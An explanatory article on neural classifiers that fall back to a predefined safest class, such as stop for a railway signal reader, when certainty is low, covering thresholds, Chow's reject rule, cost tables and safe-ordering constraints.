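# Neural classifiers that fall back to the safest class when certainty is low

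## How a classifier with a safe fallback class works

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. The input might be a photograph, and the list might be the digits 0 to 9 or a set of diagnoses. When a wrong answer could hurt someone, engineers can make the system act on the predicted class only if the network's certainty is high enough. Otherwise, the system outputs the fallback class, which the engineers chose in advance as the safest output.

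Reading railway signals is a good example. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes a real project to automate this task, with engineers from the French railway company SNCF and the aerospace firms Safran and Thales. The network receives one colour image and a box around the signal, and must return the signal's state, a job that train drivers do now. It has to work by day and by night, in very variable weather, and with signals that may be damaged or partly out of view. The paper is about training data, not fallback rules, but the task is a good illustration of both. A simplified classifier with three classes (stop, caution and proceed) is enough to show how the rule works, with stop as the fallback class.

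### From scores to an answer

For each image, the last layer of the network computes one number per class, its score. Scores can be of any size, positive or negative, so classifiers usually pass them through the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the result, which lies between 0 and 1. The results for all classes add up to 1. Suppose a picture of a green light yields scores of 0.5 for stop, 1.0 for caution and 5.0 for proceed. Softmax turns these into 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, so the prediction is proceed, the class with the highest value. People call these values class probabilities, but nothing in the formula ensures that a network is right 97 times in 100 when the top value is 0.97.

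Taking the highest value always produces an answer, and the list of classes has no entry for "none of these". If the camera is pointed at a cow, the three values still add up to 1, so one class still gets at least a third of the total. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −9.5, −9.0 and −5.0 give the same 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 as before, even if the low scores hinted that the image looked like no signal. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes always giving an answer as best-effort behaviour, and notes that it fits badly with safety-critical systems, which need guarantees.

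*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a network can lack good grounds for its answer, ambiguity and novelty. An image is ambiguous if, for example, low sun washes out the difference between a yellow lens and a red one. More training data may not help, because the camera may not have captured the information needed to tell them apart. An image is novel if it shows something absent from the training data, such as a signal design from another country or a cow.

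### The rule on three images

The rule needs a certainty score, meaning a number computed for one input that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The simplest choice is the top softmax value. It also needs a certainty threshold, the score that a prediction must reach before the system acts on it. The procedure is then short:

1. Compute the scores for the image and turn them into probabilities.
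2. Take the class with the highest probability as the prediction.
3. Compare the certainty score of that prediction with the threshold.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, output the predicted class. If it does not, output the fallback class.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, write nearly the same rule as a formula, except that theirs returns a special rejection symbol. With a fallback class $s$ in place of the symbol, it becomes

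$$m(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge t \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the image, $h(x)$ the top class, $c(x)$ its certainty score and $t$ the threshold. A prediction that passes is an accepted decision. An input that gets the fallback class because no prediction passed is an unresolved case, whatever its true class. With invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.90, three images might come out like this:

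| Image | Stop | Caution | Proceed | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, clear evening | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | proceed | accepted decision |
| Green light, low sun behind it | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.61 | stop | unresolved case |
| Red light behind a branch | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | stop | unresolved case |

In low sun, the rule makes the train brake even though the top class was right. For the red light behind the branch, the top class was already stop, so the threshold made no difference. The same is true whenever the top class is the fallback class. The threshold protects the train only by replacing uncertain caution and proceed predictions with stop. It does not catch a red light that scores 0.97 for proceed, because that score is above the threshold.

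### Where the idea comes from

The rule descends from the reject option. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for a machine that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. It had one channel for each character and another for rejection, because Chow worried most about undetected errors. In 1970, while at IBM, Chow published a second paper on the rule of rejecting an input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Rejected characters went to a rescan or to manual inspection. Chow also pointed out that rejections usually outnumber the errors they prevent, since some of the rejected answers would have been right. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

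Researchers were applying the idea to neural networks by 1989, when Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, tested a network on 2,707 digits, most of them from handwritten US zip codes. It got 3.4% wrong. To reduce the error to 1%, they had to reject 5.7% of the digits, or 9% for the handwritten ones alone. They accepted an answer only if the top output was high enough, the runner-up low enough and the gap between them wide enough. They acknowledged setting these thresholds on the same digits they used to measure the result, so the figures are probably optimistic. Engineers usually avoid this problem by choosing thresholds on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training, then testing on different examples.

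Researchers kept studying smaller networks through the 1990s. De Stefano and Tortorella (1995), in *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons*, tested a reject threshold on about 300,000 printed and hand-printed characters. De Stefano, Sansone and Vento (2000), in *To reject or not to reject*, showed how to add such a threshold to an existing classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that nobody had yet considered the reject option for deep networks, the many-layered kind used in modern image recognition. They put a threshold on the top softmax value and gave a method for choosing it that guarantees, with high probability, an error rate below a set level.

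### Unknown, hand-off or fallback

Chow's machine could set a doubtful cheque aside, but a doubtful signal can't be set aside when a train is approaching it at speed. This is where work on fallback classes differs from most of the reject-option literature. Three designs use the same threshold and differ in what happens below it.

The system can have an extra output that means "unknown", which would give the signal reader four possible answers. *Confident AI* (2022) describes the general form, in which a REJECT class is added to the possible outputs. Engineers can train the network with this label as one more class and reject an input whenever the label gets the highest score. Mao (2025) calls this the score-based formulation in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*. Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and attach the label afterwards.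 *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an input the label 0 when no class stands out clearly. In both versions, "unknown" only describes the state of the classifier, so another component has to decide whether the train brakes.

A hand-off sends the doubtful input to another decision-maker, usually a person, though Mao also covers deferral to larger and more expensive models. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) leaves the threshold to experts in the field, who can weigh the efficiency of automatic decisions against the time that human judgment takes. Handing off works for a medical scan that can wait a few hours, but less well for a moving vehicle. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that alerts its driver to take over, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". The car still has to act until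 the driver responds, so it needs a fallback as well.

A classifier with a fallback class gives a doubtful input one of its ordinary answers. The signal reader outputs "stop", which the rest of the train has to handle anyway, so it needs no new machinery. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes a similar design, in which a robot halts, for example to ask a human for help, if a learned score crosses a threshold. The robot could already halt without this design. The paper's guarantee holds only if the robot starts from a state that it can recover from, and a train has the equivalent problem if the output comes too late for it to brake in time.

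With this fallback, a real red light and an unreadable green one produce the same output. A train whose camera cannot read a green light may therefore wait for a change that has already happened. The system should also flag every unresolved case in a separate signal that does not affect the braking command. The flag lets the driver or the control room see why the train stopped. Without it, nobody can count the unresolved cases from the logs or notice that a dirty lens has doubled them.

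### Counting the outcomes

Suppose engineers run the reader on 1,000 labelled images and get the following counts, which are also invented. The last column shows the unresolved cases, for which the reader always output "stop".

| True signal | Accepted as stop | Accepted as caution | Accepted as proceed | Unresolved (output stop) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 270 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 300 |
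| Caution | 3 | 165 | 2 | 30 | 200 |
| Proceed | 1 | 6 | 450 | 43 | 500 |
| Total | 274 | 173 | 453 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of inputs with an accepted decision, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The unresolved rate is the rest, 10%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted decisions only. Fifteen of the 900 are wrong, which makes 1.7%. Geifman and El-Yaniv write the two main quantities as

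$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one, $g(x)$ is 1 for an accepted decision and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. $E$ stands for the average over all inputs. These definitions have proved durable: Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, use the same pair for forecasts. Selective risk means little without coverage next to it. A reader that accepted only the ten easiest images in a thousand might have a selective risk of zero, and it would be useless.

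Selective risk also treats all mistakes alike, which makes it inadequate for signals. A critical error is an output less cautious than the true class requires. The table has five: two stop signals read as caution, one stop signal read as proceed, and two caution signals read as proceed. Unresolved cases cannot add critical errors because they default to stop, the most cautious output. The five errors are 0.5% of all images but 1% of the 500 stop and caution images, the only ones where a critical error was possible, so a reported rate should include its denominator.

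Needless caution is the opposite mistake, in which the output is more cautious than the true class requires. It occurs ten times among the accepted decisions and another 73 times in the unresolved column, where caution and proceed signals got stop. Those 73 are wrong answers that the train acts on, whereas a design that returned "unknown" would not count them as errors. In total, 88 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, or 8.8%. The selective risk is only 1.7% because it leaves out the unresolved cases.

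To judge what the rule achieved, engineers also need to know what the network would have answered in the 100 unresolved cases. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* therefore counts right and wrong predictions separately among the outputs that the system withholds. Suppose the top class was right in 70 of the 100 cases and wrong in 30, and that 14 of those 30 would have been critical errors. Without the rule, the reader would have made 45 errors, 19 of them critical. With it, the reader gives 88 wrong outputs, 5 of them critical. The rule lowers accuracy, so it is worth having only if passing a red signal is far worse than stopping at a green one, and only if stopping is in fact safe.

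## Choosing which class is the safest

On open track, stop is the obvious fallback class for a classifier that reads railway signals, but the reasons for choosing it fail in some other places and don't apply to every classifier. Engineers therefore have to compare the consequences of each output for each possible true class, which they can do in at least three ways.

### Three tests

Let $H(a, y)$ be the harm that follows when the system outputs class $a$ and the true class is $y$. A class $s$ passes the dominance test if it causes no serious harm whatever the truth is:

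$$H(s, y) \le h \quad \text{for every } y$$

where $h$ is the most harm the engineers will tolerate. Decision theorists usually mean something stricter by dominance, namely an option at least as good as the alternatives in every case. Stop does not dominate proceed in that sense, because proceed is better at a green light.

The minimax test picks the class whose worst case is the least bad:

$$s = \arg\min_a \max_y H(a, y)$$

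The third test picks the class with the lowest expected harm:

$$s = \arg\min_a \sum_y P(y \mid u)\, H(a, y)$$

Here $P(y \mid u)$ is the share of unresolved cases whose true class is $y$. The average covers only unresolved cases because the system uses the fallback only for them.

For a classifier that reads railway signals on open track, "stop" is the safest class under all three tests. A needless stop only delays the train, because the signals behind it keep the next train at a distance. "Caution" fails the dominance test because a train that slows down can still pass a red signal, and "proceed" is worse. "Stop" therefore has the least bad worst case, a delay, so it also passes the minimax test.

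Comparing fallback classes by expected harm requires numbers for how often each error would occur and how bad it would be. In the invented test of 1,000 images, the 100 unresolved cases comprised 27 stop signals, 30 caution signals and 43 proceed signals. Suppose a needless stop counts as 1 and passing a stop signal at full speed counts as 1,000. Falling back to stop then gives a total harm of 73, and falling back to proceed gives at least 27,000. Caution would be a safer fallback than stop only if passing a stop signal at reduced speed were less than three times as bad as a needless stop. A full table of such harm values can also be used to set the threshold.

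The tests can give different results when the class that is dangerous to miss is rare. Suppose that on a quiet branch line only one unresolved image in 10,000 shows a stop signal, and the rest show proceed. Falling back to proceed then has an expected harm of 0.1 per case, compared with about 1 for stop. Proceed is therefore the safest class by expected harm, but stop is still the safest by dominance and minimax.

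The argument for proceed relies on the figure of one in 10,000, which is doubtful because some unresolved images are unlike anything in the labelled data, so nobody can estimate their true classes well. Minimax also has a flaw, because it ignores probability. If engineers applied it to every image, the reader would always output stop and the train would never move. It therefore seems sensible to choose the fallback class mainly by its worst case and to use probabilities to set how often the system falls back to it.

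Even on open track, a needless stop disrupts traffic. Picard and colleagues say that railway signals serve to keep traffic moving as well as to keep trains safe, and that larger gaps between trains reduce the number of passengers a line can carry. They still accept a justified bias in the training data that pushes the system towards the safe side, although their recommendations normally require each class to appear there as often as it does in operation.

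### Ordering classes by caution

Engineers can tell a critical error from needless caution only if the classes are ordered. One way to order railway signals is to rank class A at least as high as class B if a train that obeys A also obeys B. A train that stops also obeys a caution signal, and a train that slows down also obeys a proceed signal, so the order from highest to lowest is stop, caution, proceed. The highest class, stop, is the natural candidate for the fallback.

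Real signals can't always be ranked by how cautious they are. *FRSign* (2020), a dataset of French railway signals filmed from a driver's cabin, lists a red light for stop, a green light for go, and many states in between. A warning with a speed limit of 30 is more cautious than the same warning with a limit of 60, and a blinking green light, which means slow to 160, is slightly more cautious than a steady one. But the list also includes a white light that indicates a direction, which has no place in this order because neither direction is more cautious than the other.

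Some classes can share a rank. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes two common mistakes by road-sign classifiers. A car that reads a speed limit of 20 as 70 may accelerate to a dangerous speed. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing generally has milder consequences, since both signs alert the driver.

At each step, the train simulation in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) gives a classifier a random image that fits the train's position and the state of the signal. It then records a correct signal, a wrong stop signal or a wrong permission signal, which separates the two kinds of error. If the classifier finds no signal, nothing happens. This is reasonable for the many images without a signal, but it also means that a missed red light has no effect on the train.

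In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) retrained a standard image network on traffic-camera pictures with 11 classes, including pedestrian, bike, car and background. They sorted the classes into three groups, from most to least vulnerable: vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted a confusion as critical only if the network mistook a class for one in a less vulnerable group, such as a pedestrian for background. They treated all other confusions as harmless, because a vehicle would then behave much the same or more cautiously.

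Geissler and colleagues studied classification errors caused by hardware faults. They took 1,100 images that a network classified correctly, then flipped bits in its memory, as cosmic radiation sometimes does. Flipped bits in the stored weights mostly made the network misclassify objects as "car", the class with the most training images, and fewer than 41% of the resulting errors were critical. Flipped bits in intermediate results most often made it misclassify objects as "background", and in the worst case nearly 78% of the errors were critical. Pedestrians misclassified as cars made up about a fifth of the critical errors from weight faults. Two methods that reset implausibly large values inside the network prevented more than 99% of those.

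These percentages don't transfer to fog or low sun, but they suggest that networks don't naturally err towards the cautious class when they fail. The grouping is also crude. It counts a pedestrian classified as a car the same as one classified as empty road, and it counts a car classified as a pedestrian as harmless, even if the vehicle then brakes hard in front of a lorry.

### Enforcing an order on the scores

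Engineers can also write requirements about the order of classes into the network. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, call these requirements safe-ordering constraints. Each is a pair

$$\phi = \langle P, Q \rangle$$

where $P$ is a condition on the input that a program can check, and $Q$ is a set of comparisons between class scores, such as $y_i < y_j$, joined by "and" or "or". Whenever $P$ is true of the input, $Q$ must be true of the scores.

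For the signal reader, $P$ might be "no pixel inside the signal's box is bright enough to be a lit lamp". $Q$ would then require stop to outscore both other classes:

$$y_{\text{caution}} < y_{\text{stop}} \;\wedge\; y_{\text{proceed}} < y_{\text{stop}}$$

Unlike a certainty threshold, this constraint works even when the network is sure of itself, because $P$ depends on the image alone.

To enforce the constraints, Leino and colleagues add a self-correcting layer after the network's last layer. It works as follows:

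1. Check whether the scores already satisfy every constraint that applies to this input. If they do, return them unchanged.
2. If they do not, combine the applicable requirements and rewrite them as a list of alternatives, any one of which would be enough.
3. Move to the front of the list the alternatives that allow the network's top class to stay on top.
4. Draw each alternative in turn as a graph, with an arrow from each class that must score higher to the class that must score lower. If the arrows form a loop, no order can satisfy that alternative, so try the next. If every alternative contains a loop, return no answer.
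5. Sort the classes into an order that respects the arrows, again keeping the original top class first if possible. Then reassign the original scores in that order, with the highest going to the first class.

Suppose the reader looks at an unlit signal and computes 0.5 for stop, 1.0 for caution and 5.0 for proceed. The constraint has arrows from stop to the other two classes, so stop must rank first. The layer reorders the scores to give stop 5.0, proceed 1.0 and caution 0.5. The output is now correctly stop, but softmax gives it a probability of 0.97 only because stop received the score computed for proceed. That probability doesn't measure the reader's certainty about stop, so engineers should compute the certainty score before the correction.

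Leino and colleagues mainly had aircraft in mind. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict (no change needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The order of all five scores matters because the aircraft's exact position is uncertain, so the system averages the scores over several possible positions. One rule is that clear of conflict must not score lowest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In their worked example, the network scores the five classes 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, with clear of conflict first. The layer changes these to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which satisfies the rule without changing the top class.

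Of 45 neural networks built for ACAS Xu, 36 violated at least one of the safety rules that applied to them. With the layer, all 45 complied, and each input took about a quarter of a millisecond longer to process. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but only because the test labels came from the original networks and no test input required a change of top class. The test therefore shows that the layer leaves acceptable answers alone, but not whether its corrected answers are good. A competing method that retrains the networks lost nearly six percentage points of accuracy. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, the original network satisfied 328 of 500 constraints, the retrained one 481, and the one with the layer all 500.

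### Fallbacks set by rule or policy

Rules for what to do in case of doubt existed long before neural networks, and railway rules come closest to the signal reader's case. Transport Canada's *Signals*, in a passage on hand signals, requires staff to treat a signal as stop if they doubt its meaning or whom it is for. The Pennsylvania Code's *Signals and signs*, which covers railways at industrial plants, extends this to a signal that is displayed incorrectly or missing from its usual place. Staff must also investigate and report it at once, much as the reader should flag every unresolved case. An automatic reader would need a map of signal locations to follow the rule on missing signals, because a camera alone cannot tell a signal hidden by a branch from a stretch of track that never had one.

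At sea, the default in cases of doubt is to assume a risk of collision, rather than to take a particular action. Rule 7(a) of the collision regulations, published in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to determine whether there is a risk of collision, and adds: "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." The crew then chooses how to respond. With enough room, a change of course may be the best response. Under Rule 8(e), a vessel must slow down or stop if it needs to avoid a collision or gain time to assess the situation. Rule 2(b) allows departures from the rules when special circumstances make them necessary to avoid immediate danger. A classifier could likewise fall back to "risk" and leave the manoeuvre to a component that has more information about the surroundings.

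The laws of war contain a presumption that is harder to justify by the dominance test. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as quoted in a court judgment reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, presumes that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian. This fallback can do serious harm, because a soldier who wrongly takes a fighter for a civilian may be killed. Whether it lowers expected harm depends on the battlefield. The rule rests on a decision about who should bear the risk of a mistake, which an engineer could not derive from any amount of test data.

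OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that ChatGPT would fall back to its under-18 version if the company was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information. When the age-prediction system rolled out, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) repeated the policy but described the default as "a safer experience". OpenAI's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describes what happens when the system predicts that a user may be under 18, but does not restate the default for uncertain cases.

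Adults whom the system wrongly treats as under 18 lose access to some content. They can get it back by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document, so the mistake is easier to reverse than a train's missed slot at a junction. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common the mistake is. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had not said how accurate its age prediction was in testing.

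### When no class is safest

Stop loses its advantage if standing still is dangerous. Imagine a train with a fire on board in a long tunnel, where passengers are safer if it can reach the exit. The reader cannot make out the next signal, and there is a 10% chance that it shows stop. The harm scores below are invented:

| Output | Harm if the signal shows stop | Harm if it shows proceed | Worst case | Expected harm |
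|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Caution | 300 | 50 | 300 | 75 |
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

No class passes the dominance test, because each can lead to serious harm. The safest class is stop under minimax and caution under expected harm. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has a similar problem when it cannot read a sign. If it stops, the traffic behind may hit it, and if it drives on, it may reach the hazard the sign warned about. Geissler and colleagues mention an emergency stop as one possible response to detected computing errors. They assume that such errors then reduce the vehicle's availability but not its safety, which is much easier to defend in a car park than in a fast lane.

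Collision avoidance is harder still, because left and right are mirror images. Suppose another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. One of the ACAS Xu safety rules forbids "clear of conflict" as the top advisory in this situation, but any of the four turns would satisfy it. A turn in either direction could end in a collision, so both have the same worst case and minimax cannot choose between them. Minimizing expected harm selects the turn that looks better, which the uncertain network has already done. Returning no answer doesn't help either because, as Leino and colleagues point out, an unmanned aircraft cannot abort its computation in the middle of an encounter.

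The fallback could depend on the situation. Engineers would list the fallbacks in advance, such as "stop" on open track and "caution" in a tunnel when the fire alarm is on. ACAS Xu already uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude band. A fallback could use the same information, for instance to continue a turn that has already begun instead of reversing it. But the system can also be wrong about the situation, so the list needs a fallback for when the situation is unclear, such as when the train's position is uncertain near a tunnel entrance.

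A classifier can also fall back to a coarser label. If a network gives 0.48 to a school crossing and 0.47 to a cycle crossing, neither reaches a threshold of 0.90, but their sum of 0.95 does, and "crossing ahead" is enough to make the car slow down. This works only when the merged classes require the same action. An aircraft couldn't act on a "turn" label that merged left and right, for example.

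Engineers should also add up the probabilities of the whole group rather than assume that the runner-up classes belong to it. Leino and colleagues tested that assumption on a dataset of 100 classes in 20 groups of five. With an ordinary network, the five highest-scoring classes did not all belong to the same group for about 98% of inputs.

Engineers can also give the fallback its own hazard analysis, as they would a separate function of the system. For a classifier that reads railway signals, they would find out where the train would stop, whether passengers could get out there, what is following it and how many needless stops the line can handle in a day. Stop might still be the best choice, but the engineers would know what safeguards it needs, such as a rule against halting on a viaduct.

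The teen version of ChatGPT shows why the analysis has to include tests of the fallback itself. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, described tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group. Some protections worked, but when testers posing as teenagers used accounts linked to a parent and talked for as long as an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, the system did not alert the parent. A better age classifier would not have helped, because the accounts were already in the version OpenAI had chosen as safer.

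## Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

A full table of the harm values $H(a, y)$, known as a cost table, tells engineers how certain a prediction must be before the system acts on it. A cost can be money, delay, injury or a mixture, as long as all the entries use the same scale. For the signal reader, the table might look like this, with invented values and a needless stop as the unit:

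| Output | True signal is stop | True signal is caution | True signal is proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Caution | 200 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Proceed | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

The zeros mean that the engineers measure each cost against what a perfect reader would have caused. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns about such tables, using a German dataset on bank loans. Its table assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a customer who would have defaulted, 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, and 5 to lending to one who defaults. Elkan argues that both refusals need the same entry, because the bank ends up with the same money either way. Otherwise the totals are wrong when the mix of customers changes. The decision on each customer is still right, because adding a fixed amount to every entry in one column does not change which output has the lowest cost. Engineers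 can therefore use the signal table to set a threshold, but not to compare the total cost of running trains on two lines, because it leaves out the delays from correct stops.

### Comparing expected costs

Engineers calculate the expected cost of output $a$ in the same way as the expected harm of a fallback class, but for a single image $x$ instead of all unresolved cases:

$$\bar{H}(a \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(a, y)$$

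Elkan's rule is to choose the output with the lowest expected cost. That output may belong to a less probable class, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A classifier with a fallback class makes a narrower comparison, between the top class $k$ and the fallback class $s$. It should accept the top class only if

$$\bar{H}(k \mid x) \le \bar{H}(s \mid x)$$

On a line whose signals show only stop and proceed, this gives a threshold directly. Let $p$ be the probability of proceed. Outputting proceed has an expected cost of $1000(1-p)$, because it does harm only if the signal shows stop. Outputting stop has an expected cost of $p$. The reader should therefore accept proceed if

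$$1000(1-p) \le p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p \ge \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.9990$$

With softmax, the score for proceed must exceed the score for stop by at least 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The threshold of 0.90 in the first example was far too low for these costs and let the reader accept the green light on a clear evening. That image had a 0.01 probability of stop, so with the full cost table the expected cost is about 10 for proceed and about 1 for stop, and the reader should have stopped the train.

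The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 0.9901, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.9999. Elkan shows that every sensible two-class cost table can be reduced to one number in this way. Engineers need a roughly correct estimate of how many times worse a collision is than a delay, but they don't have to put a price on a collision.

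### Chow's rule as a special case

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), follows from the same comparison if every error has one cost and every rejection has another. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost $r$. The top class is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest class probability, so this is also its expected cost. The system should accept it if

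$$1 - p_{\max} \le r, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p_{\max} \ge 1 - r$$

Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, derived the rule for any number of classes while working on a system that read symbols on maps. With $K$ classes, the top probability is never below $1/K$, so a rejection cost of $1 - 1/K$ or more means the system never needs to reject anything. For three classes, that limit is two thirds of the cost of an error. Hjort said the user should in principle specify $r$, but noted that people usually try a couple of values on labelled examples and look at the resulting error and doubt rates.

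The rule is still in use. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, analyses tests in which a language model scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model has a 90% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, the same as from declining, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 90%. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $1 - t$.

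A fallback class has no fixed rejection cost. Stop costs nothing if the signal shows stop, so its expected cost is the probability that the signal shows something else. In the two-class case, this barely changes the threshold. If an error costs 1,000 and a rejection costs 1, Chow's threshold and the fallback threshold are both 0.9990 to four decimal places. Chow's other assumption, that all errors are equally bad, is a bigger problem.

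### Where the remaining probability lies

Suppose that two images each have a probability of 0.99 for proceed. In one, the other 0.01 belongs to caution, and in the other it belongs to stop:

| Stop | Caution | Proceed | Expected cost of proceed | Expected cost of stop | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 | proceed |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.99 | stop |

The top probability is the same, but the right output differs. With this cost table, proceed is at least as good as stop if

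$$1001\, p_{\text{stop}} + 10\, p_{\text{caution}} \le 1$$

A top probability of 0.90 is enough if the remaining probability all belongs to caution, but it must reach 0.9990 if the remainder all belongs to stop. A single threshold on the top softmax value would have to be 0.9990 to cover the worse case, and the reader would then stop needlessly at the first image. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the expected costs directly, or by approximating that comparison with thresholds for pairs of classes.

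The narrower comparison also misses cases where a third output is better than both the top class and the fallback. Take an image with probabilities of 0.0008 for stop, 0 for caution and 0.9992 for proceed:

- Proceed has an expected cost of $0.0008 \times 1000 = 0.80$.
- Stop has an expected cost of $0.9992 \times 1 \approx 1.00$.
- Caution has an expected cost of $0.0008 \times 200 + 0.9992 \times 0.5 \approx 0.66$.

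Caution has the lowest expected loss for this image, even though the signal is certainly not showing caution. Slowing down makes a collision less damaging if the signal is red, and loses only half as much as stopping if it is green. In such cases, caution is the best output when the probability of a stop signal is between about 0.06% and 0.25%. Below that range the train should proceed, and above it the train should stop. A signal reader that compares only proceed and stop would switch between them at 0.1%. It is simpler to test, but its expected loss on this image is higher than necessary by 0.14 times the loss from a needless stop.

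### When the probabilities are wrong

These calculations assume that the network's probabilities are correct. Suppose the two-class reader computes 0.9995 for proceed when the true probability is 0.99. The expected cost of proceeding is then 10 instead of the calculated 0.5, and the reader outputs proceed when it should output stop. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) notes that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities contain errors.

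A threshold calculated from costs can also make a system useless. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested classifiers that route requests to an IT help desk, with costs of 0, 1 and 5 for the different outcomes. In seven set-ups with prompted language models, the calculated threshold made the system defer every request, so it avoided routing errors only by routing nothing. For four classifiers trained on the task, thresholds chosen on calibration data reduced the cost. Elkan likewise recommended finding the threshold by experiment when a classifier's probabilities are too extreme but rank examples roughly correctly.

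Probabilities can also be wrong because the mix of classes in the training data differs from the mix on the railway line. Suppose engineers train the two-class reader on equal numbers of stop and proceed signals, and it gives stop a probability of 0.002 for an image. That is above the limit of about 0.001, so the train stops. If only one signal in ten on the line shows stop, Elkan's correction for the changed mix reduces the probability to about 0.0002, and proceed becomes the better output. Without the correction, the training data and the cost table both push the output toward stop, although the cost table already accounts for the danger of missing a stop signal. If stop signals are more common on the line than in the training data, the uncorrected probability of stop is too low, which is dangerous. The correction assumes that only the mix has changed, so it does not help with a new design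 of signal.

Sometimes engineers know only that a probability lies within a range. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, leave a case unclassified if the range includes values on both sides of the cutoff. They show that this minimises the worst-case regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best choice, provided that abstaining has no larger worst-case regret than choosing either class. The signal reader can use the same test with stop in place of abstention. If the chance of a stop signal is between 0.05% and 0.2%, choosing stop costs at most 0.5 more than proceeding, while choosing proceed costs up to 1.0 more than stopping, so stop is the better choice.

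### If nobody can state the costs

Medical experts, at least, have made judgments similar to weighing delayed trains against a collision, although many engineers would object that the figure of 1,000 is made up and that nobody can make such a comparison. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, asked ten specialists how probable a diagnosis must be before they would act on it. Such a threshold implies a cost ratio. A doctor who removes any mole with at least a 10% chance of being malignant treats a missed malignancy as nine times as bad as a needless operation.

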